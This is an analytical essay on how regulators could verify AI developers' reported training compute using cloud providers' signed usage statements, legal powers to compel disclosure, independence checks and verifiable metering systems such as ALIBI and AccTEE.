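Suppose the invented developer's provider signs, "To the best of our knowledge, the customer's use of our services in 2026 was consistent with its reported training compute." This is almost worthless as evidence, because the provider could truthfully sign it whether the developer had reported 10^23 FLOP or 7 × 10^25. The provider allocated 22 million H100-hours, which could have produced anything from zero to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the 16-bit peak.

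A useful statement includes enough detail for the checker to do the calculation. The invented statement below covers the developer's 10,000 accelerators, a quarter of which arrived 33 days late.

| Item | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Customer | Example AI Ltd and its two subsidiaries, covering all 14 accounts listed in Annex A |
| Period | 1 July to 9 October 2026, 00:00 UTC (100 days) |
| Site and chips | Oregon; 7,500 Nvidia H100s from 1 July and another 2,500 from 3 August; serial numbers in a confidential annex |
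| Hours allocated | 22.0 million accelerator-hours |
| Hours active | 18.0 million accelerator-hours; we counted an hour as active if the chip ran a program for any part of it |
| Largest job | 4,000 chips and 6.0 million accelerator-hours, based on network traffic between machines |
| Exclusions | Chips the customer obtained through resellers; chips on which we host the customer's models for our own clients |
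| Customer's declaration | The customer told us that the largest job trained Model X; we have not verified this |
| Method | Hours from the assignment log, compared with billing records; activity from chip measurements taken once a minute; we counted the 0.4 per cent of hours with missing measurements as active |
| Signatory | Name and position of the responsible officer, the date, and any investment we hold in the customer |

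A checker can calculate an upper limit from the hours and chip model without relying on the developer. Counting missing measurements as active errs toward a higher total, which is safer for an upper limit. The checker can use the exclusions to decide what to ask the developer and other providers. The provider puts the customer's declaration on its own line to avoid vouching for something it doesn't know.

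This statement would show that no single job at this provider exceeded the American threshold, assuming the network records identified the largest job correctly. It would not show whether the largest job exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it would have done if its utilisation was above about 47 per cent of the 16-bit peak. To find out, the checker would need to measure utilisation or get it from the developer.

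The developer might reasonably object to publishing all this, because its competitors would learn how many chips it had, when they arrived and how large its main job was. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators high-level usage data on request and keeping the details confidential unless an investigation needs them. The provider could also sign a limit instead of an exact figure. A statement that no job used more than 14 million H100-hours would show that none exceeded 10^26 FLOP, even in FP8, and would reveal much less.

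To look for developers that divide their training among several clouds, Heim and Egan suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding names that appear on two lists without revealing the rest of either list. Two providers could each list customers close to a compute threshold and learn only which customers they had in common. A regulator could then ask both providers for full statements.

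### Carbon reports as a precedent

Besides billing records, large cloud providers already produce customer-specific reports on carbon emissions. AWS does this through its Customer Carbon Footprint Tool, Microsoft through its Emissions Impact Dashboard, and Google through Google Cloud Carbon Footprint. The AWS tool breaks down a customer's emissions by region and service, among other categories, according to Computer Weekly's *AI, energy, and the new rules of cloud sustainability competition*. Large providers can therefore attribute part of their operations to individual customers and routinely report the result.

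An accelerator-hour statement should be easier to produce than an emissions statement in one respect, because the provider already knows which customer had which accelerator. For an emissions statement, it has to divide the emissions from shared buildings, networks and cooling among its customers, and each customer's figure depends on how it does so.

The carbon tools are a weaker precedent for assurance. Computer Weekly mentions no independent check of an individual customer's figures, and the tools provide a dashboard rather than a signed statement. Even if an outside auditor approved a provider's total emissions, the provider could still divide a correct total wrongly among its customers. For training compute, an auditor would need to trace one customer's hours back to the assignment log.

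Each provider chooses its own method for these tools. AWS, Microsoft and Google disclose different things at different levels of detail, and Computer Weekly reports that customers can't easily use the tools to compare the same workload across the three clouds. Statements about training compute would also be hard to compare if one provider counted an hour as active whenever a program was running and another counted it only when the chip was busy for most of the hour.

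## Can a provider be compelled to disclose or attest?

A cloud provider may be able to sign a precise statement about a customer's computing but prefer not to. How far the law can make it cooperate depends on what the checker wants. The smallest request is for existing records, such as invoices and the assignment log. Answering a written question, such as how many of the invented developer's 10,000 accelerators were active in August, may require the provider to look up data and do some calculation. A signed statement is the largest request, because the provider has to create a new document and take responsibility for it.

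Most legal powers to obtain evidence cover existing records. A subpoena for documents generally doesn't oblige anyone to create new ones. Some US agencies can demand written answers under oath, which comes close to compelling an attestation. But no US or EU law appears to require a cloud provider to certify a customer's training compute.

### When the developer agrees

The simplest route requires no compulsion. The developer waives confidentiality and instructs its provider to reply directly to the checker, so the developer can't edit the reply. A company similarly authorises its bank to confirm a balance to the company's auditor.

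Standard cloud contracts typically forbid each side to disclose the other's confidential information unless the other side approves or the law requires it. A developer can therefore generally permit its provider to disclose the developer's usage. It can't waive confidentiality for information that belongs to the provider, which may include negotiated prices, but these matter less for checking training compute than hours and chip types.

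A provider may refuse to disclose or attest. Standard terms give customers access to their own billing data, but they don't usually require the provider to answer a third party's questions or sign anything. A large developer could negotiate this duty before it commits to a contract, when it has the most bargaining power. The clause would need to set a deadline and cover every account, follow-up questions, and any computing the provider supplies outside its billing system.

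If a developer rents through a reseller, the cloud provider's customer is the reseller, so the reseller would have to give its own consent.

A legislature could use this route by requiring developers above a threshold to sign a waiver. The regulator would then have access to records without a new law on cloud companies, although a provider could still decline to write a statement.

### What a US agency can demand without consent

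The main obstacle for a US agency is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which controls when providers of communication or computing services may disclose their customers' data. The act protects the contents of communications, such as emails, more strictly than records about the customer, which include invoices and usage logs.

Section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code bars a provider that serves the public from voluntarily giving a customer's records to a federal or state agency, unless an exception such as consent or an emergency applies. The statute lets the provider give the same records to anyone who is not a "governmental entity", so a cloud company could send a developer's usage records to a private auditor without the developer's consent, but not to California's attorney general. The company's contract with the developer would normally prohibit both disclosures.

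A government agency can compel a provider to disclose customer records under 18 U.S.C. § 2703, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. With a subpoena, the agency can obtain only a short list of basic facts. For any other record, it needs the customer's consent, a warrant or a special court order, apart from a narrow exception for telemarketing fraud.

Congress wrote the subpoena list with phone and internet accounts in mind, so applying it to rented accelerators takes some guesswork. The table shows how the list might apply to the kinds of records a cloud provider holds.

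| Record | Is a subpoena enough? | Relevant item on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and address | Yes | Name and address |
| Bank account that paid | Yes | "Means and source of payment" |
| Date the customer's service began | Yes | Length of service |
| When each machine started and stopped | Arguable | "Session times and durations" |
| Type of machine, such as p5.48xlarge | Arguable | "Types of service utilized" |
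| Amount paid | Probably not | None |
| Chip activity and power draw | Probably not | None |

If a court accepted both arguable readings, a subpoena could obtain the type and running time of every machine, which is enough to calculate accelerator-hours. If it rejected both, the agency would learn that Example AI Ltd was a computing customer and which bank account it used, but not how much computing it bought.

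The agency could get the rest with the special court order, but only if it offers "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation already under way, which rules out routine checks. California and New York enforce their AI laws with civil penalties, so a suspicion that a developer had misjudged the 10^26 threshold would not normally be enough. A warrant has the same drawback because it requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Prosecutors might be able to use the order or a warrant if they suspected a developer of lying to investors or a federal agency about its computing.

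The act is more useful for preserving records. If an agency asks, a provider must keep the records it holds for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days.

#### Does the act cover a rented cluster?

These rules apply to a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines as providing computer storage or processing "to the public" through an electronic communications system. A company that rents GPU machines to anyone who opens an account fits this description.

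It is harder to tell whether a provider serves the public when it offers a cluster to only one or a few customers. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and SpaceX rents out Colossus under a few negotiated contracts. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company was not serving the public when it let a contractor use its internal email system. A court might apply the same reasoning to a private cluster. But Microsoft also sells similar computing to anyone through Azure, so a court could treat the OpenAI supercomputer as part of a public service.

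If the act does not cover a cluster, the cluster's records are easier to obtain. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in an archived manual that the act's drafters thought services available to the public needed stricter regulation. The operator of a private cluster could volunteer its records if its contract allowed, and an agency could use an ordinary subpoena without the limits in section 2703. The same is probably true of a company that leases racks of chips to a developer, since it provides equipment rather than processing.

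### Which agencies can demand a signed answer?

When a company produces business records for a federal court, an employee often certifies in writing that the company made the records at the time of the events they describe and kept them in the ordinary course of business. The employee is vouching for the records, but not for any conclusion about what the customer trained.

The Federal Trade Commission can require written answers under oath through section 6(b) orders, which it used to study partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It could order a provider to state how many accelerator-hours it had allocated to a developer, and the sworn answer would effectively be an attestation.

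But the FTC would need a purpose related to its own work on competition and consumer protection. A study of access to computing would probably qualify, as would a suspicion that a developer had misled its customers. A general wish to help California check which developers are above 10^26 FLOP might not qualify. It is also unclear whether a 6(b) order counts as an "administrative subpoena" under the Stored Communications Act. Even if it does, the FTC could use it to get only the short list of records about an ordinary cloud customer who has not consented.

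Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, also lets the President require reports, records and sworn testimony from any person to administer the act. The Commerce Department uses this power for compulsory surveys of industries. It could ask every known provider the same questions about the same period, which would help to find computing that a developer had left off its list. The government must normally keep confidential answers secret, so the public might never see the result. The power also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, and questions about named cloud customers would again face the limits in the Stored Communications Act.

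A provider might also object that an order forces it to express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The number of accelerators a provider allocated is a plain fact, so an order to report it is easier to defend than an order to report whether the work looked like training.

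### The Commerce Department's two proposals

The Commerce Department twice proposed rules that would have produced regular reports about large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January, would have made US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs. The cloud trade bodies objected to the reporting duty. A foreign reseller would have reported to its US supplier, which would have passed the report to the department.

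In each report, the provider had to identify the customer and disclose that a training run existed. These reports would have done little to confirm the figures of the best-known developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American. The duty to report also depended on what the provider knew, so a provider that never looked at a customer's work might have had little to report.

The second proposal, in September 2024, relied on the Defense Production Act and covered American companies. They would have had to report every quarter if they had trained, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report if they had acquired, or planned to acquire, a cluster with a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cloud company would have had to report owning such a cluster, regardless of who rented it.

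The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s to reach in a 16-bit format, or about 51,000 in FP8. But about 38,000 H100s can train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The developer would have had to report that run, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster, so the government would have had only the developer's report.

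Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. Both relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The department could in principle still adopt the identity checks in the January proposal, because they rested on an order that Trump issued on 19 January 2021 and that the rescission left in place.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the January proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the department's 2026 agenda and named no rule on identifying cloud customers among those planned, completed or withdrawn. This is only weak evidence that the agenda omits such a rule, because the firm selected rules that affect international trade. The agenda includes a rule on risks from "certain transactions involving data centers",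 but the department does not expect to act on it within a year.

### Rules that follow the chips

The government has since concentrated on Chinese companies' use of American chips, mostly through export controls. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 15 January, a company seeking a licence to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China must certify that the recipient will screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access. The company must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them.

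Under a broader rule that followed on 16 November 2026, overseas data centres must identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) adds that exporters need a licence to supply overseas data centres that remotely provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in the restricted countries.

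The rule's end-use controls apply above a Total Processing Performance of 12 million, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, summed across chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would need more than four years at their 16-bit peak to perform 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. The rule can therefore cover operators far too small to train a model above that threshold, but it provides only the names of users and not how many hours they used the chips.

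It also leaves out most of the computing that matters for the state laws, since a data centre in Texas that serves an American developer is not overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security has not treated cloud services as exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that would let the bureau regulate and license remote access to controlled chips. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. If it becomes law, the bureau could presumably make usage reports a condition of a licence, but only for the foreign access the bill covers.

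Investigators can also seek information about a cloud company from its suppliers. The Commerce Department suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing to Chinese customers, had broken export controls. In May 2025, the department asked Megaspeed's supplier, Nvidia, for records, The Korea Times reports. A chip maker's sales records can show how many accelerators a cloud company bought, but not which customers used them.

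Suppliers can use their contracts to ask for information about who rents GPUs, which US agencies have struggled to require. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia would not sell chips to customers that rent out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Nvidia would need that information to apply the limit.

### Can the European Commission question a cloud company?

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request documentation from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", along with any additional information it needs to assess whether that provider complies with the Act. "Provider" here means the model's developer, so the article gives the Commission no power over a company that only rents out the chips.

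The Commission can still obtain cloud records from the developer. Developers must document the computational resources they used for training, and "additional information" is broad enough to include invoices, usage exports and order forms. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would find it harder to insist on a signed statement from the cloud company, because the developer can't supply one if the cloud company refuses to write it.

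Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Access to a model does not reveal how many accelerator-hours were used to train it, and the article does not mention inspecting a third party's data centre.

When the European Commission investigates a very large online platform, Article 67 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows it to demand information from other businesses that may reasonably know about the suspected infringement. A similar provision in the AI Act would let the Commission ask Amazon or Microsoft about a developer's cloud usage.

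Some cloud companies come under Article 91 because they also develop models. The Commission can ask Google about Gemini's training, including Google's internal record of the chips it allocated. But the request has to concern Google's own compliance, so the Commission couldn't use it to obtain records of Anthropic's usage of Google Cloud.

### The state laws, and a bill that went further

The California, New York and Illinois laws impose duties on developers of frontier models. None requires a cloud provider to identify customers, keep usage records or report a training run merely because it rents out accelerators. As in Europe, a company such as Google can be covered as a developer without having to report on its cloud customers. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 would most easily get cloud records in the usual way, by having the developer instruct its provider to release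 them.

California came close to regulating clouds directly. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
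- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks before each further use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, and when;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

These duties would have filled several gaps in today's evidence. Seven years is long enough to cover an original training run and later modifications, whereas Google deletes rows from its protected billing table after two years. The operator's assessment, dated before the run, would also have recorded what the provider believed its customer was doing.

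The bill only required operators to decide whether a customer's computing was "sufficient" to train a covered model, which is a question about capacity. They did not have to calculate the customer's training compute. The bill also used the same high cluster threshold as the Commerce Department's second proposal, so it would have missed the same smaller clusters.

### Records and providers abroad

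An American provider can't avoid a valid US order by storing its logs in another country. Since 2018, the Stored Communications Act has applied to records within a provider's possession, custody or control, wherever it keeps them. But the country where the records are stored may forbid their transfer. China's Data Security Law, for instance, prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when disclosure would conflict with European law.

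A US statute provides a special procedure for conflicts between US disclosure demands and foreign law, but it covers only the contents of communications. For usage records, a provider has to rely on older case law. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not automatically prevent a US court from ordering it. Courts weigh the interests of both countries, how important the documents are, and whether the party seeking them could get the information elsewhere. If a developer in California has its own copy of the exported records, that would count against forcing a foreign provider to break its own country's law.

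A US subpoena may not reach a foreign provider with no presence in the United States. When Commerce Department agents checked Megaspeed's sites in person, they worked with Singapore's police.

The US ban on volunteering records applies to disclosures to US federal and state bodies. Read literally, it would let an American cloud company answer a request from the European Commission without the developer's consent. That reading is less certain because the law has a separate exception for certain orders from foreign governments, and the company's contract with the developer would probably still forbid the disclosure. The developer's consent would remove both obstacles.

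Trade secrets are usually a reason to restrict who sees the records, not to withhold them. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information, and US federal employees can face criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. The provider, like the developer, has secrets to protect, such as its prices, its spare capacity or how often its chips fail.

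### Should providers have to know their customers?

Egan and Heim proposed bank-style identity checks for cloud customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). In a comment to the Commerce Department that year, they recommended that providers identify customers above a high threshold, initially 10^26 operations, and look for signs of fraud or evasion. They also suggested that the government collect figures every six months on how much computing each region of the world rented, so it could spot customers splitting their work to stay below the threshold.

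The proposal targets the weakest part of a provider's records, the customer's identity. A verified identity would make it easier to add up one developer's hours across its accounts, subsidiaries and resellers. To confirm an American developer's figure, the scheme would also have to cover domestic customers, as Heim and colleagues propose.

Opponents of the January 2024 proposal worried that it would harm privacy and trust. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule could create "the appearance, if not the reality" of inappropriate government interference with foreign users. It also argued that the government had not shown clear evidence that the rule was necessary or would work.

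The privacy objection is much stronger against the proposed identity checks than against a scheme with a compute threshold. The checks would have covered foreign customers in general, including someone renting a small web server, unless the provider earned an exemption. A threshold of 10^26 operations would affect a small number of companies and few private individuals, and the records would mostly describe machines. The companies would still have commercial secrets to protect.

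In 2021, commenters told the Commerce Department that providers had no uniform practice for collecting customer information, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment. Most commenters who discussed costs expected them to be substantial. Checking millions of small accounts would be expensive, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million, so a $50,000 investigation of the customer would add less than 0.04 per cent.

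Some commenters also thought that malicious customers could get around identity checks. A high threshold helps here as well, because a shell company that spends $140 million on computing attracts more attention than one that spends very little. It doesn't solve the problem of resellers, whose customers the original provider may never deal with, so the January 2024 proposal extended to foreign resellers.

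The risk that customers will move to providers abroad is harder to dismiss. Commenters told the bureau that foreign customers might do so, and Heim and Egan themselves warned that the United States could push customers towards less regulated countries if it acted alone. Heim and colleagues write that their scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption".

A developer that sells to Europeans or Americans would still have to count its training compute if it moved training to a country without customer checks, because the European and American thresholds apply to the model wherever the chips are. The evidence would be weaker, though, because the records would belong to a provider that American and European regulators might be unable to question.

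## Can a provider's statement be trusted?

The law rarely forces a cloud provider to certify a customer's training compute, so most statements will come from providers that agreed to sign, often at the developer's request. The bills behind such a statement are hard to falsify because buyer and seller both check them, but the statement is easier to falsify, especially when the provider has a financial interest in the developer.

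### Reasons to believe the provider

A good statement takes its figures from billing records. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019), a paper on metering cloud usage, observes that providers and customers both have an incentive to manipulate usage claims. But their incentives conflict on a bill, so each checks the other.

The customer's side of this check is fairly weak. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* points out that cloud companies measure usage themselves, and that customers have nothing like the trusted meters that utilities provide. A developer can log when its machines start and stop, but its log may differ slightly from the provider's. If the invented developer's log started five minutes late on each of its 1,250 machines, it would miss about 830 accelerator-hours out of 22 million. That difference is too small to matter, and a large overcharge would still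 be easy to spot.

Falsifying old bills is also a lot of work. The provider would have to change its accounts and usage records, and the customer would have to change its accounts to match. The payments would still appear in both companies' bank records.

A provider that signs a false statement also takes a legal risk. Under US law, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. A false letter to a private auditor could lead to a fraud claim instead. But these risks deter a provider only if it thinks someone might find out, and vague wording such as "to the best of our knowledge" makes a deliberate lie harder to prove.

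### Reasons to doubt it

Suppose the provider correctly bills the invented developer for 22 million accelerator-hours, then tells a regulator that it allocated only 12.4 million. A buyer would dispute an inflated bill, but neither company has a reason to object to this statement. The provider has been paid the right amount, and the developer may welcome the lower figure because it is further from a legal threshold. Neither would have a reason to object to an inflated statement either, if the developer wanted to impress investors.

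A provider may also want to please a customer it depends on. Microsoft supplied most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, for example, and Anthropic reportedly supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A take-or-pay contract gives the provider some protection, but the provider will still want the customer to renew.

A provider that owns shares in a developer has a more direct interest in the developer's success. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $190 billion at the end of June 2026, so a regulatory problem that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would cost Amazon $1.9 billion on paper. Google's interest in DeepMind is even more direct because it owns the company.

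Heim and colleagues write that closely linked firms have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They apply this to companies that build data centres for their own AI products and to close partnerships between a cloud provider and a developer. They do not cite a case in which a provider falsified a report.

Even a cloud provider that owns a stake in the developer has some reasons to tell the truth. Large providers have thousands of other customers, including governments, who might leave if they learned that the provider had lied to a regulator. The provider would also lose money on its stake if a scandal damaged the developer. The stake makes the provider's signed statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

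A bigger danger than outright lying may be that a provider that wanted to help the developer would choose the most favourable definition whenever it had a choice. It might count an hour as active only if the chip was busy for most of it, or leave out an account that the developer used for testing. Each choice might be defensible, but together they could lower the total substantially with little legal risk. Precise definitions in the statement protect against this better than the threat of prosecution does.

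### Spot checks, whistleblowers and independence rules

Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and ad hoc investigations to make sure providers declare their large clusters, along with a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips. For linked firms, they want more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they propose rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. A provider that broke these rules could lose its operating licence or access to advanced chips. They also mention using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

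A spot check works best on current usage. Suppose the hypothetical developer's accelerators are at a site with 6,250 eight-GPU machines, and the provider has falsely recorded 500 of the developer's machines as idle. An inspector who picks 30 machines at random from the whole site has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of the 500. Picking only from machines that the provider recorded as idle would raise that chance.

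The inspector would still need an array of tools, without which even someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. A power reading could show that a supposedly idle machine was busy, but not which customer was using it or what for. The visit also has to be a surprise, since the provider could otherwise pause the work. Even a surprise visit can't show what the machines were doing last month.

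Only a few people may need to know that a provider's letter to a regulator contains a false total. Many more would have to help falsify the assignment log for hundreds of machines, and any of them might later reveal the actual usage. A checker should therefore ask for the log as well as the total.

Strict independence rules would be the hardest remedy to introduce, because they could require companies to undo investments worth tens of billions of dollars. A lighter rule could bar anyone who is responsible for the developer's account, or whose pay is linked to its share price, from signing the statement. This would reduce personal conflicts of interest, though the signatory would still work for a company with a stake in the result.

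### Three grades of independence

The table divides providers by their relationship with the developer and suggests the checks that suit each one.

| Provider | Main reason to favour the developer | Most useful outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated cloud | It wants to keep the customer | An audit report on billing controls; comparing the provider's revenue with the developer's costs |
| Cloud with a stake in the developer | It also gains if the developer's value rises | An independent accountant who traces the developer's hours to the log; comparison with the site's capacity |
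| Parent company | It owns the developer and shares its profits and losses | Comparison with the site's capacity; spot checks; whistleblowers |

A cloud provider that owns no shares in the developer can still belong in the middle row if it gets a third of its revenue from that developer. SpaceX is unusual because it depends on Anthropic's payments but also owns a competing AI developer. It might want a regulator to be strict with its rival, so a checker couldn't safely assume that any error in SpaceX's statement would favour Anthropic.

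#### What a SOC 1 report covers

In a SOC 1 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's internal controls for customers whose own financial statements depend on the service. A company that outsources its payroll, for example, needs some assurance that the payroll firm calculates wages correctly. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

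If the report covers cloud billing, the accountant might test whether only authorised staff can change usage records, or whether the hours in a sample of invoices match the metering system. Good results would make the provider's hours more likely to be right in general. This is useful for an unrelated cloud provider, where carelessness is a bigger worry than collusion.

But a SOC 1 report leaves out most of what a checker of training compute needs:

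- The provider's management decides which systems and controls the report covers, and it may leave out the meter or a cluster it built for one customer.
- The accountant tests samples and does not certify each customer's total. If the accountant drew 40 invoices at random from 100,000, the chance of including any of one developer's 12 monthly invoices would be about 0.5 per cent.
- The report can leave out the controls of a subcontractor, such as a second cloud that supplies some of the chips.
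- The accountant has no reason to test utilisation, distinguish training from inference, or count FLOP.
- Senior managers who collude can override controls that work well against ordinary mistakes.

The report also doesn't cover a letter the provider later writes to a regulator. Even if every billing control works, someone in another department could type 12.4 million into the letter instead of 22 million.

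SOC 1 reports are normally restricted to the provider, its customers and their auditors, so a regulator might need permission to see one. If the provider has a stake in the developer, it would be better to have an accountant check the statement itself. The accountant could trace the 22 million hours to the assignment log, compare a sample of delivery dates with signed acceptance records, and ask why any of the developer's accounts are missing. Preferably, the regulator should choose the accountant, because letting the provider choose and pay its own auditor creates another conflict of interest.

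#### Comparing revenue with costs

A checker can also compare what the provider earned from the developer with what the developer says it spent. The amounts should agree after adjusting for prepayments, credits and taxes. If the provider recorded $60 million from the invented developer but the developer recorded $35 million, an account or contract may be missing from the developer's records.

Matching payment amounts don't prove that the reported hours are right. The hypothetical developer pays $60 million under a fixed contract, so both companies could truthfully report the payment and still lie about the hours. If they reported 12.4 million hours instead of 22 million, a checker might notice that the price looks high, at $4.84 an hour instead of $2.73. The companies could reply that the developer received premium service, or that the price was part of a wider share deal.

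A parent company may have no revenue from its own lab to compare, because a group's combined accounts leave out sales between its companies. Google's accounts can't show what DeepMind "paid" for its chips, whereas CoreWeave's can show revenue from a customer. Google could record an internal charge for each lab, but managers could change it without any money leaving the group.

#### Comparing the statement with the site's capacity

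Every accelerator in a data centre has to appear in the provider's records, even if it is idle, so a checker can test a statement against the whole site. The invented site has 50,000 H100s, which provide 120 million accelerator-hours in 100 days. The table shows a true account and a false one that hides 4,000 of the developer's chips.

| Use of the site | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|
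| The developer | 22.0 million hours | 12.4 million hours |
| Other customers | 80.0 million | 80.0 million |
| The provider's own work | 10.0 million | 10.0 million |
| Idle or under repair | 8.0 million | 17.6 million |
| Total | 120.0 million | 120.0 million |

To hide 9.6 million hours, the provider has to put them on another line. If it adds them to other customers' hours, those customers could contradict it. Reporting the chips as idle is safer, but it raises the site's idle share from 7 to 15 per cent, which would look strange when AI companies are short of chips.

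A site-wide electricity bill might not reveal the hidden work. If a busy H100 draws 600 watts more than an idle one, that work would add about 5.8 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, the full site would use about 174 gigawatt-hours in that time, and normal variation in the other customers' work could easily account for a 3 per cent difference. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hidden chips could perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a model above the European threshold. The checker would need power readings for smaller groups of machines.

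When the provider is the lab's parent company, the weak point in such an account is the line for the provider's own work, because it includes the lab's training. The checker would have to ask the provider to split that line between the lab and the group's other teams, then test the split with spot checks or interviews.

### Can anyone meter usage without relying on the provider?

Computer scientists were studying this question well before governments set compute thresholds. *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services*, a 2011 position paper by Sekar and Maniatis, argues that customers should be able to verify both that their programs physically consumed the resources on the bill and that this consumption was justified under a policy they had agreed to. For example, a program might use ten hours of processor time because the provider put it on an overloaded machine, when it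 would otherwise have needed only six.

In 2013, Chen and colleagues built ALIBI, an early system for checking cloud bills. Cloud providers usually run a layer of software that divides a physical machine among several customers. ALIBI puts a small monitoring program underneath that layer to measure how much memory and processor time each customer receives. The program reports its measurements to the customer, who can compare them with the bill. A security chip signs a fingerprint of the program, so the customer can check that the provider has not replaced it.

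ALIBI lets the customer rely less on the provider's billing software but still requires trust in the monitor and the hardware that attests to it. ALIBI measures memory and processor time, not the operations of an AI accelerator.

Later systems used a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which software it ran without revealing the data. One of them, VeriCount by Tople and colleagues, combines hardware and software isolation to meter programs so that both sides can use the measurements to settle disputes.

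Time is difficult to measure inside an enclave, Intel's protected area. Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) argue in *AccTEE* that VeriCount misused the enclave's clock. Requests for the time pass through software that the provider controls, so the provider can delay the answer and make the customer's usage look longer. Another system, S-FaaS, avoids the clock by running a second program that only counts processor cycles. According to Goltzsche and colleagues, this works but doubles the processor time required.

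#### Counting instructions with AccTEE

AccTEE avoids the clock by counting the instructions that a program executes. The process has four steps:

1. The customer converts its program to WebAssembly, a format that runs on many kinds of computer.
2. A tool adds counting instructions to the program and signs a record that it has done so.
3. An enclave on the provider's machine checks that record, runs the program and keeps the count.
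4. The enclave produces a usage log. Intel's attestation system lets both sides verify that the agreed code produced it on a genuine Intel processor.

If a program always runs a group of five instructions together, AccTEE adds five to the counter at the end of the group. For some loops, it multiplies the number of instructions by the number of repetitions and updates the counter once. In one test on a machine-learning program that classifies images, counting added 34 per cent to the running time without these shortcuts and 3 per cent with them.

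Instructions also differ in how much work they require. Goltzsche and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the WebAssembly instructions they measured took fewer than ten processor cycles, but a few, such as some divisions and square roots, took more than 50. AccTEE can therefore give each instruction its own weight. In principle, a checker could use these weights to count FLOP by setting them to one for floating-point operations and zero for everything else.

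On 29 test programs, counting added 4 per cent to the running time on average and 9 per cent at most. Running inside the enclave took much longer, on average 2.1 times the normal running time. A job that normally takes 100 minutes would take about 210 in the enclave and 218 with counting as well. Most of the largest slowdowns occurred when a program needed more protected memory than the enclave had.

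Those slowdowns show that AccTEE is far from being able to support large-scale AI training. The processors in the test had 93 megabytes of usable protected memory. One copy of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, almost 9,000 times as much. Later processors have far more protected memory, but AccTEE runs only on ordinary processors, and AI training runs mainly on accelerators.

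Both sides still have to trust Intel's hardware and attestation service, and either inspect the counting code or rely on someone who has. Goltzsche and colleagues did not address attacks that extract secrets from the hardware indirectly, for example through timing. Their design called for running the counting tool from the second step in its own enclave, but their prototype did not do this.

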